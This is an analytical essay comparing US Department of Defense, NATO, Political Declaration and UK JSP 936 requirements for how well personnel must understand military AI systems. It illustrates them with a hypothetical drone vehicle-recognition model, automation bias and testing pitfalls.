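# How much understanding of military AI the US, NATO and Political Declaration texts require

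## What the three texts are and why they ask for understanding

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from payroll and recruiting to sorting surveillance images and recommending targets. Three policy texts from 2020 to 2023 require people to understand such systems. The US Department of Defense (DoD) adopted the first for itself. NATO members agreed on the second. The US State Department launched the third, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and sought endorsements from other states. Each text states the requirement in a sentence or less, and none defines the words that set its strength ("appropriate", "appropriately", "sufficiently").

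### Who issued them, and what kind of texts they are

The DoD principles came first. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, spent 15 months consulting industry, universities, officials and the public, then sent its recommendations to Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, in October 2019. The department based its five principles on these recommendations and announced them in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. They say that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The requirement for understanding is part of the "traceable" principle.

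A memorandum from the Deputy Secretary (Department of Defense, 2021) dates the principles' adoption to 21 February 2020 and reaffirms them for all the department's AI, "of any scale", in warfighting and business applications. The same five principles therefore cover a payroll tool and a targeting tool. They are internal policy, through which the department's leadership directs its own staff. Congress did not enact them, and no other country is party to them.

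That department now has two names. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order making "Department of War" a secondary title, which officials may use in correspondence, public statements and non-statutory documents, according to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). A permanent change needs legislation. The House of Representatives passed a defence bill containing the new name in July 2026, the Associated Press reported in *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026), but the change has not become law, so "Department of Defense" remains the legal name.

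NATO's text followed on 21 October 2021, when the alliance's defence ministers agreed its first AI strategy (NATO, 2021). The published summary lists six principles of responsible use for all types of AI applications, one of them headed "Explainability and Traceability". In the summary, "Allies and NATO commit" to develop and deploy AI in line with these principles, a political commitment that the governments make to one another. According to the summary, the principles leave existing national and international obligations unchanged and serve as a baseline, since some allies already had principles of their own. NATO revised the strategy in July 2024 and made further implementation of the 2021 principles one of its priorities (NATO, 2024).

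The American and NATO lists clearly overlap. Michael Horowitz, then a DoD official working on emerging capabilities, said this was "not an accident" in remarks published by the US Air Force's Air Education and Training Command. He attributed the overlap to common values and a shared view of when and how to use AI.

The Declaration took the same ideas beyond the alliance. The State Department unveiled it on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at a summit on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had organised. The first version had twelve sets of practices, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article from the American Society of International Law. States endorsed a revised version with ten measures, which came out in November 2023. There were 32 endorsing states on 1 November and 47 later that month, as Vergun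 reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. By the first meeting of endorsing states in March 2024 there were 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Those states planned three working groups. The process stopped with the change of US administration in 2025, according to an analysis at Just Security.

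Endorsing the Declaration creates no legal duty. Shawn Steene, a DoD adviser who helped to develop it, and the military lawyer Chris Jenks state in their commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), that its guidelines are non-binding and neither add to nor alter a state's obligations under international law. But endorsing states do promise to put the measures into practice and to release "appropriate information" about how they are doing so.

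The choice of a non-binding form was disputed. Many states and campaign groups wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. An official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, quoted in the American Society of International Law's article, called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The United States preferred guidelines because it held that existing law covers military AI and because guidelines leave armed forces room to adapt.

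None of the three texts was meant to slow down military AI. Esper announced the DoD principles with a call to "accelerate the adoption of AI", and one of the four stated aims of NATO's strategy is to speed up adoption. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, spoke at the Hague summit of "responsible speed". So it seems fair to read the demand for understanding as a condition on using AI that the drafters expected armed forces to be able to meet.

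### Why learned models raise the question

The Declaration's definition of AI is broad, covering machines that can do work for which people would otherwise have to use their own intelligence. Software can fit that definition without learning anything. For example, an air-defence program might have a rule to sound the alarm when an object flies towards the ship above a set speed and below a set height. If the alarm goes off for an airliner, an engineer can find the rule that fired and see what was wrong with it.

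A learned model has no such rule to find, because its behaviour comes from training on data. Suppose developers want a model to recognise military vehicles from the air. They collect many thousands of aerial images in which people have labelled each vehicle as military or civilian. The model begins as a large formula containing millions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. A training program gives the model an image, compares its output with the human label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the outputs mostly match the labels, even though nobody has written a rule for telling military vehicles from civilian ones.

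People call such models opaque because their developers can print out every number in a model but cannot tell from the numbers why it classified a particular lorry as a military vehicle. Researchers have techniques that partly explain such a result, but none gives an explanation as plain as the air-defence rule.

Opacity matters more because the models can fail in ways that people don't expect. Training reinforces whatever works on the training images, which may not be what the developers intended. If most of the military vehicles in those images stood on open ground and most of the civilian ones on roads, the model may have come to rely on the background as much as on the vehicle. It will then do well on similar images but may misclassify a tank on a road. Snow, smoke, camouflage netting, a new camera or a vehicle type missing from the training data can cause similar errors. The model will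 usually still produce an answer, possibly with a high confidence score, so the screen may not show that the image was unlike the training images.

Testing helps, but a single test score can hide the problem. Suppose a team tests a model on 1,000 images, 900 from summer and 100 from winter. The model gets 98 per cent of the summer images right (882) but only half of the winter ones (50), which is no better than tossing a coin. Its overall score is 932 out of 1,000, or 93 per cent. A second model that scored 93 per cent in both seasons would look the same in a summary, but it would be much more useful to a unit deploying in winter. If the team had tested both models only on summer images, the first would have scored higher, with 98 per cent against 93.

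US officials had this sort of gap in knowledge in mind. In May 2023, Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, listed the dangers: designers may do poor work, testers may do too little, and users may not adequately understand a system's contexts and limitations. Better engineering deals with the first two, but the third concerns people who may have had no part in building the system.

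### The drone, the operator and the commander

Suppose, for example, that a drone carries a camera and a learned model that recognises military vehicles. When the model detects one, it draws a box around it on a screen. An operator watches the screen and decides whether to look closer at each box, report it, pass it on as a possible target or ignore it. The operator's commander approved the use of the system in this area. The engineers who trained the model and the staff who tested it are somewhere else, and the operator may never meet them.

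The model here is part of a decision-support system, software that recommends or ranks options for a human to decide on but does not fire weapons. Steene and Jenks stress that the Declaration covers such systems as well as weapons, "from the battlefield to the boardroom". Having a human make the decision protects against the model's errors only if that human is in a position to notice them.

People often do not notice, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Steene and Jenks describe people who over-trust a machine and go along with its recommendations "reflexively or thoughtlessly". They also hold that knowing a system's capabilities and limitations reduces the risk. That is an empirical claim, and it matters because the Declaration names automation bias as one of the things that understanding should guard against.

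Reasonable trust can become misplaced, as another example with invented figures shows. A model marks 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly marks 5 per cent of civilian ones. The operator first works near a front line, where half of the traffic is military. Out of 1,000 vehicles, the model marks 475 military and 25 civilian ones, so 95 per cent of its boxes are right and the operator reasonably learns to trust them.

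Then the unit moves to a highway where only 20 vehicles in 1,000 are military. The model now marks 19 of those and 49 of the 980 civilian vehicles. Its error rates have not changed, but nearly three in four of the vehicles it marks are civilian. An operator who knows only that the model is "95 per cent accurate" has no reason to expect this, and neither does a commander who approved the move based on the same figure.

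Knowing how often the model is wrong, and how the mix of traffic affects the reliability of a box, would have warned both of them, whereas knowing how the model's numbers combine to produce a box would not. In other cases, knowing how the model works may give a warning that error rates don't. For example, engineers who could see that the model relied on open ground might predict a failure that had not yet appeared in any test.

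The key phrases in the three texts differ in who should understand military AI and what they should understand about it. The table gives the Declaration's measure on training. Another of the Declaration's measures covers whether defence personnel can inspect and audit how a system was developed.

| Text | Who must understand | What | To what degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, "traceable" principle (2020) | "relevant personnel" | "the technology, development processes, and operational methods" | "an appropriate understanding" |
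| NATO, "Explainability and Traceability" (2021) | nobody named | "AI applications" | "appropriately understandable and transparent" |
| *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (November 2023) | "personnel who use or approve the use" | "capabilities and limitations" | "sufficiently", for "appropriate context-informed judgments" |

For the drone, the question is what each person must know before the system flies. The operator might need to know why the model put a box around a particular lorry, or only that its boxes are unreliable on a civilian highway. The commander might have to study the test results for each season, or might be allowed to rely on a testing office that has studied them. Somebody has to know which images the model was trained on, but that person may not have to be in the unit.

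## The Pentagon's "traceable" principle, phrase by phrase

The DoD's requirement for understanding is a single 42-word sentence. Most of the wording comes from *AI Principles*, the short October 2019 report in which the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, made its proposal. The department kept the middle of the Board's sentence and changed the beginning and end. The Board explained each principle in a longer supporting document.

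| Part of the sentence | Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | Department of Defense, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "DoD's AI engineering discipline should be sufficiently advanced such that" | "The Department's AI capabilities will be developed and deployed such that" |
| People | "technical experts possess" | "relevant personnel possess" |
| Understanding | "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods" | the same words |
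| Link to AI | "of its AI systems" | "applicable to AI capabilities" |
| Closing clause | "including transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation" | the same words, with "including with" in place of "including" |

The Board's study drew on more than 100 experts, almost 200 pages of public comments, a classified "red team" session and an exercise that tried out the principles on policy scenarios. The Board's 16 members, all technologists, approved the result at a public meeting, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*. They took the name "traceable" from the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The United States had approved those principles that May.

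The Board acknowledged that the department would decide on the final wording. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), attributed most of the later changes to lawyers adapting the language to the department, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). He said the "spirit and intent" had survived.

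### "Developed and deployed such that"

The Board's opening words set a standard for a profession. In its report, the Board compared AI with civil and chemical engineering, noting that people put up bridges and buildings before those fields had matured and that many accidents followed. It wanted the department to build up AI engineering as a discipline too. But such a standard is hard to apply to a single project, because the DoD's engineers could be very good on the whole while nobody understood the model in a particular drone.

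The adopted sentence is about AI capabilities, so an official can apply it to that drone. "Should" also became "will", but the department dropped the demand that its AI engineering be "sufficiently advanced".

The adopted wording covers both development and deployment, so a contractor would fall short if it documented a model thoroughly but delivered it to a unit without the documents. The principle also covers software that the department buys, since the Department of Defense memorandum of 2021 applies the principles whenever the department "develops, procures, and deploys AI". The wording doesn't specify who must ensure that personnel understand the system, which could be the contractor, the office that runs the programme, the testers or the unit itself.

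How long the requirement lasts is also unclear. The "reliable" principle calls for testing across "entire life-cycles", but "traceable" has no such phrase. Suppose the contractor retrains the drone's model on new images six months after delivery. The operators understood the old version, but people could argue about whether the new one counts as a fresh deployment. The Board seems to have wanted checks to continue after deployment. In the supporting document, it suggested probing systems throughout their lives with hypothetical cases to look for bias, brittleness and conditions that no longer match the training data.

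### "Relevant personnel"

The Board wrote "technical experts" where the department wrote "relevant personnel". Navy Times reported that Shanahan cited this as an example of the department going further than the Board, because the new phrase is broader. The department did not define "relevant personnel".

Under the Defense Innovation Board's wording, a commander could know nothing about a model without breaching this principle, provided that the experts knew enough. But elsewhere in the supporting document, the Board wrote that commanders, operators and legal advisers need "appropriate understanding of the technologies under their authorities".

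The Board returned to the point under "responsible", arguing that people can answer for a decision only if they know enough, or meet certain "epistemic thresholds". It compared this with consent, which must be voluntary, intentional and informed. A commander who picks a system without adequate information about its behaviour has not made an informed choice. The Board had therefore dealt with experts under "traceable" and with commanders and operators mainly under "responsible". The department's edit allowed "traceable" to cover all of them.

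The wording still allows a programme office to conclude that the relevant personnel for the drone are just its engineers and testers. Shanahan's explanation counts against that conclusion, because a phrase that covered only the experts would not be broader. So does the "responsible" principle as adopted, under which DoD personnel "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" in using AI. An operator who knows nothing about when the boxes on the screen are wrong can hardly judge them with care.

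The Board wanted the "governable" principle to provide for "human or automated disengagement" of deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. The department kept the ability to switch such systems off but removed the words about who or what does it, which makes the principle less helpful for judging how much an operator must understand. A person with that job must know the intended behaviour well enough to recognise a departure from it, but the operator may not need to if software does the job.

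Even on the broad reading, "traceable" governs how the department develops and deploys its AI and puts no personal duty on commanders or operators. If a unit receives the drone with no briefing, the department has fallen short of the principle, not the operator. The operator's own duty, under the adopted "responsible" principle, is to use judgment and care, and that principle doesn't mention understanding.

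Some sources still use the Board's wording even though it has been replaced. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German defence-electronics company HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives the "technical experts" version as the DoD's principle. Anyone relying on the paper would reasonably think that the principle leaves operators out.

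### What they must understand

The department kept the Board's phrase "an appropriate understanding" unchanged. The Board thought the appropriate level would vary with the use, and quoted a 2016 American statement about weapons to the effect that no single standard fits every system. Neither the Board nor the department defined the three things to be understood, which the principle lists next.

Understanding "the technology" presumably includes knowing that the drone's boxes come from a learned model, with the weaknesses common to such models. "Development processes" would cover how the developers collected and labelled the images, and how they trained and tested the model.

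"Operational methods" is harder to interpret. It could mean how the system operates, such as the confidence score above which it draws a box, or how the unit operates the system, such as a rule that a second person checks each box before anyone passes it on as a target. The Board probably meant both, since it wanted operators and commanders to learn how a system works, how it should perform and how to use it safely and effectively.

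The word "and" joins the three objects, so mastering one of them is not enough. An operator with hundreds of hours on the drone may know its operational methods better than any engineer, but may not know that the developers collected all the training images in summer. That fact about its development matters when the drone is used in winter. How much of the development history an operator needs depends on what is "appropriate", but in some cases the operator will need to know at least part of it.

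The department's change from "of its AI systems" to "applicable to AI capabilities" loosened the link to any particular system, but a general course in machine learning would probably still not satisfy the principle. Read literally, the new phrase might allow it, because such a course teaches technology applicable to AI capabilities, even if an operator could pass it knowing nothing about the model on the drone. But the principle opens by tying the understanding to how the department develops and deploys its AI, and the design of one drone has little effect on what a general course teaches.

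The three objects do not include operating conditions, meaning the environments, targets and uses for which a system was designed and tested. The "reliable" principle addresses them by calling for AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses. An operator who doesn't know the defined uses cannot tell when the unit has gone beyond them, so it makes sense to read the two principles together and count the defined uses among the things relevant personnel should know.

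### The closing clause

The wording of the clause about methodologies, data sources and documentation changed twice. In the Board's version, "including" introduces further things for the experts to understand. The department changed this to "including with", which means that it develops and deploys its AI using open methods and documents so that people can understand it. The 2021 memorandum went back to "including". Either change may have been accidental.

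Without the word "with", relevant personnel must understand the data sources, whereas including it means the sources must be open to inspection, and it is less clear that anybody has to inspect them.

The Board wrote that design methods, documents and data sources should go to "the appropriate DoD stakeholder", so by "transparent" it meant open to people inside the department, not to the public. It recommended two kinds of document that were then new in the technology industry, model cards and datasheets. A model card is a short standard document that states a model's purpose, training data, measured performance and known limits. In a datasheet, the people who create a dataset record their assumptions, when and from whom or what they collected the data, how they cleaned and labelled it, and which uses it does and does not suit.

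For systems in the field, the Board suggested reviews after each deployment and logs showing who had used a system and for what purpose. It noted that small platforms have little weight and power to spare for storing data, a trade-off it thought might need research. A small drone could well be such a platform.

### Traceability, auditability and explainability

Suppose the drone's model puts a box around a civilian lorry, the operator reports it as a military vehicle, and an investigator wants to know what went wrong. The model is traceable if she can use records to identify the version on the drone that day, the images used to train that version, and the people who chose those images. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artefacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at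 a given time.

Auditability depends on who can examine the evidence. If only the contractor can see the images, its engineers can trace the error, but the investigator has to trust their findings. She may also want to rerun the tests herself, which requires access to the model and the test data as well as the reports.

Explainability means accounting for what the model does, including why it drew this particular box. In a ship-recognition example from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, a model cannot tell whether a fishing boat is military or civilian. The software's heatmaps colour the parts of the image that most affected each label, and they show that the boat's harpoon wrongly raised the score for "military". An officer can discount the error immediately, without opening any records. But the heatmaps don't show how the model came to associate harpoons with warships, and to find that out somebody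 would probably have to go through the training images.

These properties can occur separately. The investigator may have every record and full access to the model and still be unable to say why it marked that lorry. A contractor can supply heatmaps for a model whose training data it has lost. None of this guarantees that anyone understands the system, because a complete and well-organised set of records may sit on a server without any operator having read it.

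The DoD principle covers traceability and auditability but does not mention explaining individual outputs. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the department's terms with those of the US standards agency NIST. It found explainability "at best implicit" in the department's guidance at the time.

The Board had discussed explainability under "reliable", as one possible way of verifying a model. It thought that seeing the logic behind recommendations was critical to trust, at least in the near term. But it also thought the level of explainability should depend on the mission, with more for systems on which lives depend. It hoped that research on reproducing AI results would help with the opacity of models, the "black box" problem. It would be odd to make that problem a research task while requiring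 every system to solve it.

Some readers have nevertheless taken the principle to require more. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* reported that decisions made by automated systems should be "traceable", although the adopted text applies the idea to technology, processes and methods. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB based their own traceability principle partly on the DoD's and took it to mean that a user must understand both a result and how the system derived it. They concede that current methods can achieve this only partly. For some systems, an "appropriate" understanding may well include explanations of single outputs, particularly where operators have no other way of catching errors, but under the DoD text that has to be argued case by case.

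### Whether records amount to understanding

A sceptic could reasonably object that the principle requires records but describes them as understanding. Most of the concrete measures in the Board's explanation of "traceable" are records of some kind. *Responsible AI* (2022), a training course on the principle from the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre, summarises the requirement under four headings: transparent methodologies, data transparency, auditability and clear documentation. All four describe material that people could consult, and none involves finding out what those people know.

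The department's first steps also emphasized documentation. According to JAIC's *The DoD AI Ethical Principles*, a March 2020 call for bids required companies to document how they had dealt with the principles. Officials have an obvious reason to prefer this approach, since they can check that a model card exists in minutes but would have to test 40 operators to find out whether they all understand a model.

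The wording counts against the sceptic, because relevant personnel must "possess" the understanding, and they get none from a file they haven't read. *Outlining Traceability* (2021), a study of how policy documents use the term, describes traceability as connecting human understanding of a system's operation, and of the decisions behind it, with records of how the system was built and what it did. On that view, records are there for people to learn from, and different people can learn different things from them.

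For the model whose good overall score hid its failures on winter images, the testers study the full results. The commander needs the results broken down by season before approving a winter deployment, and the operator may need only a warning that the boxes are close to worthless in snow. Neither has to read the whole file, but nobody could have written the warning without it.

The reply works as a reading of the text, but in practice someone has to find the winter result, know that the unit leaves in January, and tell the operators, and the principle assigns that job to nobody. Longer files can make it harder, and the Software Engineering Institute's course itself warns that more transparency can mean more complexity. JAIC seems to have recognised that paperwork would not be enough, because in the same weeks it began training a pilot group of staff to carry the principles back to their own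 teams. The pilot was a small start, and its members worked on building, testing and buying AI.

Operators can also understand a system without keeping records. They may learn from months of use that the boxes are poor in snow, and never write it down. They would then have much of the understanding the principle calls for, but the closing clause would still not be met, and the unit would lose the knowledge when they left.

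Good records may also show that a decision was a bad one. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) distinguishes how a system, its tests and its approval relate to one another from whether the evidence justified putting the system into use. For example, an investigator might trace the commander's approval of a system for winter use to a test report based entirely on summer images. The approval would have been a mistake even though the records correctly connected it to the system and its tests.

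The records also have to describe the right model. Azarang surveyed 47 commercial platforms for releasing software and AI systems, and found none that by default records a digital fingerprint of everything that determines an AI system's behaviour, such as the model version, instructions and settings. Many record version numbers, but a version number can stay the same when the system changes. Military programmes may keep better records than these platforms do by default. Where they don't, an operator could study the test report carefully without knowing that it describes a model no longer on the drone.

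## NATO's explainability and traceability principle and how Britain applies it

The "Explainability and Traceability" principle in NATO's 2021 strategy requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through review methodologies, sources and procedures. These include "verification, assessment and validation mechanisms at either a NATO and/or national level". The main difference from the DoD principle is that NATO's describes the system without specifying who must understand it.

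### A property of the system

The DoD requires relevant personnel to "possess" an understanding, so if the drone's operators know nothing about its model, that is evidence that the department has fallen short. NATO requires the application to be understandable, so an ally that delivered the drone with a clear model card and full test results could say it had met the principle, even if no operator had seen them.

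"Understandable" implies an audience, since a description that satisfies a machine-learning engineer may mean nothing to an infantry officer. "Appropriately" therefore has to cover both how clear the system must be and to whom. NATO's other principles suggest who some of these people are. One calls for "clear human responsibility". Another calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves. As with the DoD's "governable" principle, whoever does this must know how the system should behave. But each ally still has to decide which people need that knowledge.

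NATO's principle covers applications "at the various stages of their lifecycles", so it clearly still applies after a contractor retrains the drone's model, whereas the DoD text leaves this open.

NATO's principle is weaker on records, with only "sources" and "procedures" where the DoD principle mentions auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Its grammar is also loose. *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026), from the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture fund that NATO members back, reprints the principle without the words "through the use of". The original treats review methodologies as a means of making an application understandable, but in the fund's version they seem to be among the things that people should be able to understand.

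### An account of the system or of each output

"Explainability" could mean a general account of the drone's model, covering what it is for, which images its developers trained it on, and how often and where it makes mistakes. Or it could mean an explanation of each output, such as why the model put a box around a particular lorry.

The general reading fits the text better, because the principle applies to "applications" and the mechanisms it lists normally test whole systems. NATO's summary doesn't define verification or validation, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) gives the usual engineering distinction. Verification shows that a system meets its requirements, and validation shows that it meets its users' needs. If the contract for the drone requires 90 per cent accuracy without specifying seasons, a model that fails in snow can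 pass verification. Validation should catch the failure if the testers know that the unit will fly in winter. Neither process would show an operator why the model marked a particular lorry.

The strategy's purpose supports the same conclusion, because a demand to explain every output would have ruled out many of the learned models that the allies wanted to adopt faster. The word "appropriately" still allows for explanations of outputs where more is at stake. An ally could reasonably want them for a system that nominates targets but not for one that schedules lorry maintenance.

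The words "and/or national" allow an ally to test its own drone under its own rules, and the principle does not require the ally to share the results.

### The Review Board and the certification standard

In October 2022 NATO announced the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which was to put the principles into practice. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, industry, a university or civil society. According to NATO's summary of its functions, the Board would produce toolkits, guide NATO's own bodies and give allies a place to compare methods. It also had to avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to the adoption of AI.

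The most important planned product was a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO described it as a process standard, which normally means an assessor checks whether a team has taken the right steps, such as recording where its data came from. Such a certificate would not show that the drone's model works in snow or that its operators know when to distrust it. NATO's own bodies would have to comply with the standard once it existed, but allies could choose whether to use it.

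Work on the certification standard began on 7 February 2023, and the Board expected to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence still described the Board as developing it. The NATO Innovation Fund wrote in June 2026 that NATO "is building relevant frameworks" for AI and several other technologies, and the Fund assesses companies with its own framework. As of December 2026 there is no public certification standard or toolkit from the Board. NATO staff may have internal drafts, but outsiders can't use them to judge what "appropriately understandable" means in practice.

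In the meantime, the Board's plan relies on the leaders of NATO's AI projects to report periodically on how well they follow the principles. These self-assessments may prompt useful questions, but they leave the people who want a system to succeed to judge whether others can understand it.

Two other NATO documents extend the principles but do not make the explainability and traceability principle more precise. The 2022 summary of NATO's autonomy implementation plan confirms that all six principles apply to autonomous systems that use AI, and gives the Review Board a role in putting them into practice. In the revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO keeps the six principles and promises "standards, assessment templates, review processes" and an alliance-wide network for testing. It also acknowledges, nearly three years after the allies committed themselves to verification and validation, that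 it needs a better picture of which testing services, skilled testers and certification bodies exist.

The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) in Germany distributes a public *AI Handbook* to NATO commands and defence ministries to give military leaders a clear understanding of what AI is and the problems it brings. It lists opacity and automation bias among the risks. The handbook is educational, and no system has to pass a test based on it.

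### Britain's "understanding" principle

NATO left much to its members, so a national example better shows what the principle can require. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five British principles. One of them, "understanding", requires that relevant individuals appropriately understand "AI-enabled systems, and their outputs", and that designers build the means for this understanding into the systems.

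This requirement again refers to people, but its phrase for them is as undefined as the DoD's "relevant personnel". It also mentions outputs, which neither the DoD nor NATO does. *Understanding for AI in UK Defence*, a web page that the ministry's research laboratory helped to produce, reprints the policy's explanation that the knowledge people need depends on their role and the system. That knowledge may include the system's purpose, the right environment for it, when not to use it, how well it performs and how it can fail.

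The policy then acknowledges that some learned models are "difficult to fully explain" because of their "black box" nature. Instead of fully explaining them, the ministry must be able to audit the systems or their outputs thoroughly enough to satisfy the people who are formally accountable. Auditors could check 1,000 of the boxes produced by the drone's model against what was really on the road, without learning anything about how the model produced them.

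That is a sensible fallback, but it depends heavily on the people who have to be satisfied. An audit of 1,000 summer images wouldn't show how the system performs in winter, and a commander who didn't think to ask about winter might be satisfied too easily. The accountable person needs to understand the system well enough to know which audit to ask for.

Britain's principle also covers the need for suppliers, allied forces and civilians to understand British systems, although the policy rejects absolute transparency as neither desirable nor practicable.

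### Who must know what under JSP 936

The ministry published its detailed rules in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. JSP 936 applies to all the ministry's staff who develop or use AI, from researchers to end users. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

JSP 936 acknowledges the limits of explanation more openly than the 2022 policy. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision in terms people can understand, and says that what matters is "the effectiveness and performance of these systems". Testing can show a system's overall level of risk, and officials can decide on that basis whether to use it.

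JSP 936 requires each project to identify the groups of people who deal with the system, work out what each group does with it, and set the level of understanding each needs to do that responsibly. It doesn't set a fixed syllabus for each rank. The table shows the more specific requirements. A risk owner is the person who answers for a system's risks.

| Who | What they must or should have | Force |
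|---|---|---|
| Operators and risk owners | A clear definition of the operating conditions | Must |
| Risk owner, before reuse or retraining of a model | Enough information to understand the risk, such as known errors and weaknesses | Must |
| Senior officer responsible for AI in an organisation taking over a system | An understanding of the risk of using it, and acceptance of that risk | Must |
| People who work with a model's outputs | Suitable explanations of the outputs, and measures of uncertainty they can follow | Should |

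Britain requires knowledge of what a system can do, but not an account of how it reaches each result, even though its 2022 principle mentions outputs. If the developers tested a drone's model only on summer images, the operators must learn that its operating conditions exclude winter. Britain only recommends explaining why the model marked a particular lorry.

The rule about retraining covers a case that the DoD principle does not. Before anyone reuses or retrains the drone's model, the risk owner must have enough information about the model to understand the risk. After an update, testers must check both the old behaviour and the new, because a model that has learned to recognise a new vehicle can get worse at recognising the others.

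JSP 936 also describes a limit on traceability that better record-keeping can't remove. In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and back again. They often can't do this with a learned model, because no particular line of code makes it recognise a lorry. The project must instead show that the training method and the data together meet the intent of the requirement.

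These requirements are less strict than the word "must" suggests. The cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that cannot comply should understand the risk and plan how to reach compliance.

*How much understanding is sufficient?*, another page in the same set, addresses more directly who needs to know what. It suggests that operators need practical knowledge of a system's behaviour, limits and failures, that decision-makers need a broader grasp of its capabilities and risks, and that developers need the full technical documentation. This division seems about right for the drone, but the page is meant to prompt discussion in project teams and is not a rule.

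### Who signs

JSP 936 bases the level of approval on how serious the ethical risk is. Critical and severe risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the investment committee. The individual service or agency can approve moderate and minor ones.

The rating measures the risk that remains when safeguards are "in place and working as intended". If the drone team lists "the operator checks every box" as a safeguard, that could lower the rating and send the decision to a more junior level. This assumes that operators can spot the model's mistakes. A careful approver would want evidence that they can, especially given what is known about automation bias.

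AI in "kinetic effects", meaning the use of physical force, gets special attention. The public text doesn't settle whether that covers a drone that only suggests targets, but there is a good case for treating such a drone as covered. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that Alex Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told the ministry's outside ethics advisers that decision-support systems in targeting are a high-risk use. Blanchard argued that a wrong output does harm only if a person accepts and acts on it, so safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard it.

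Each of the ministry's main organisations must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance with auditable evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that 17 organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, had such an officer by October 2025. These officers make sure that their organisation has people and procedures for testing and certifying systems. They do not do that work themselves, so their assurance can be no more reliable than the evidence those people give them.

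That evidence may still be thin. The same report describes the ministry's work on responsible AI as at "a formative stage". In their statements, the officers all identified a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem. Because the ministry was assessing itself, these admissions deserve more weight than the report's praise for the ministry's progress. JSP 936 had already noted in 2024 that no AI-specific role in the ministry had a set competency profile.

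Outsiders can check only part of the system. According to the laboratory's page *JSP 936*, Part 2 of JSP 936, which contains the risk assessment toolkit, is not public. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) criticises the ministry for secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards. The Defence AI Centre published more guidance in 2026, in a handbook for people who build and supply military AI. *AI and Defence*, by the lawyer Whittaker, describes the handbook's templates for model cards and for "system cards", which cover the whole system around a model. The handbook's section on law and ethics was still in development at the time.

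### Different standards in one coalition

Britain's rules are much more specific than NATO's principle, and another ally could meet the principle with much looser ones. That becomes a problem when the two fight together. Suppose an allied drone reports a military vehicle to a British officer, who must decide whether to order a strike. The drone uses the model that scored 93 per cent overall but no better than chance in winter. British rules would require the officer's own operators to know about the winter restriction, but the ally may have recorded only the overall score and consider that "appropriately" transparent. Both governments can say that they follow the principle, but the officer has no way of knowing that the report is unreliable in winter.

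One could reply that NATO meant the principles as a baseline and never promised a uniform standard, so differences above the minimum are to be expected. Coalitions also cope with other differences in national rules. For example, many allies have banned cluster munitions, but the United States has not.

This reply works as a defence of the text, but it doesn't help the British officer much. A baseline keeps out poor practice only if people can tell when someone has fallen below it, and "appropriately" is too vague to measure against. The certification standard might have provided a measure, although allies would have been free to ignore it. The comparison with cluster munitions is also weaker than it looks, because coalition members can find out who uses those munitions but can't tell from a vehicle report whether the model that produced it was well tested.

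Britain has tried to deal with this through its own rules. Before using foreign AI, the responsible senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and JSP 936 lists AI outputs among the things partners may share. Read broadly, the requirement would cover the vehicle report as well as the drone. But no senior officer can examine each report as it arrives, so the allies would have to share test results and known weaknesses beforehand. The UK Ministry of Defence called the details of working with partners' AI "a live discussion" in 2024. In October 2026 the government was still working with allies on NATO's approach, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026).

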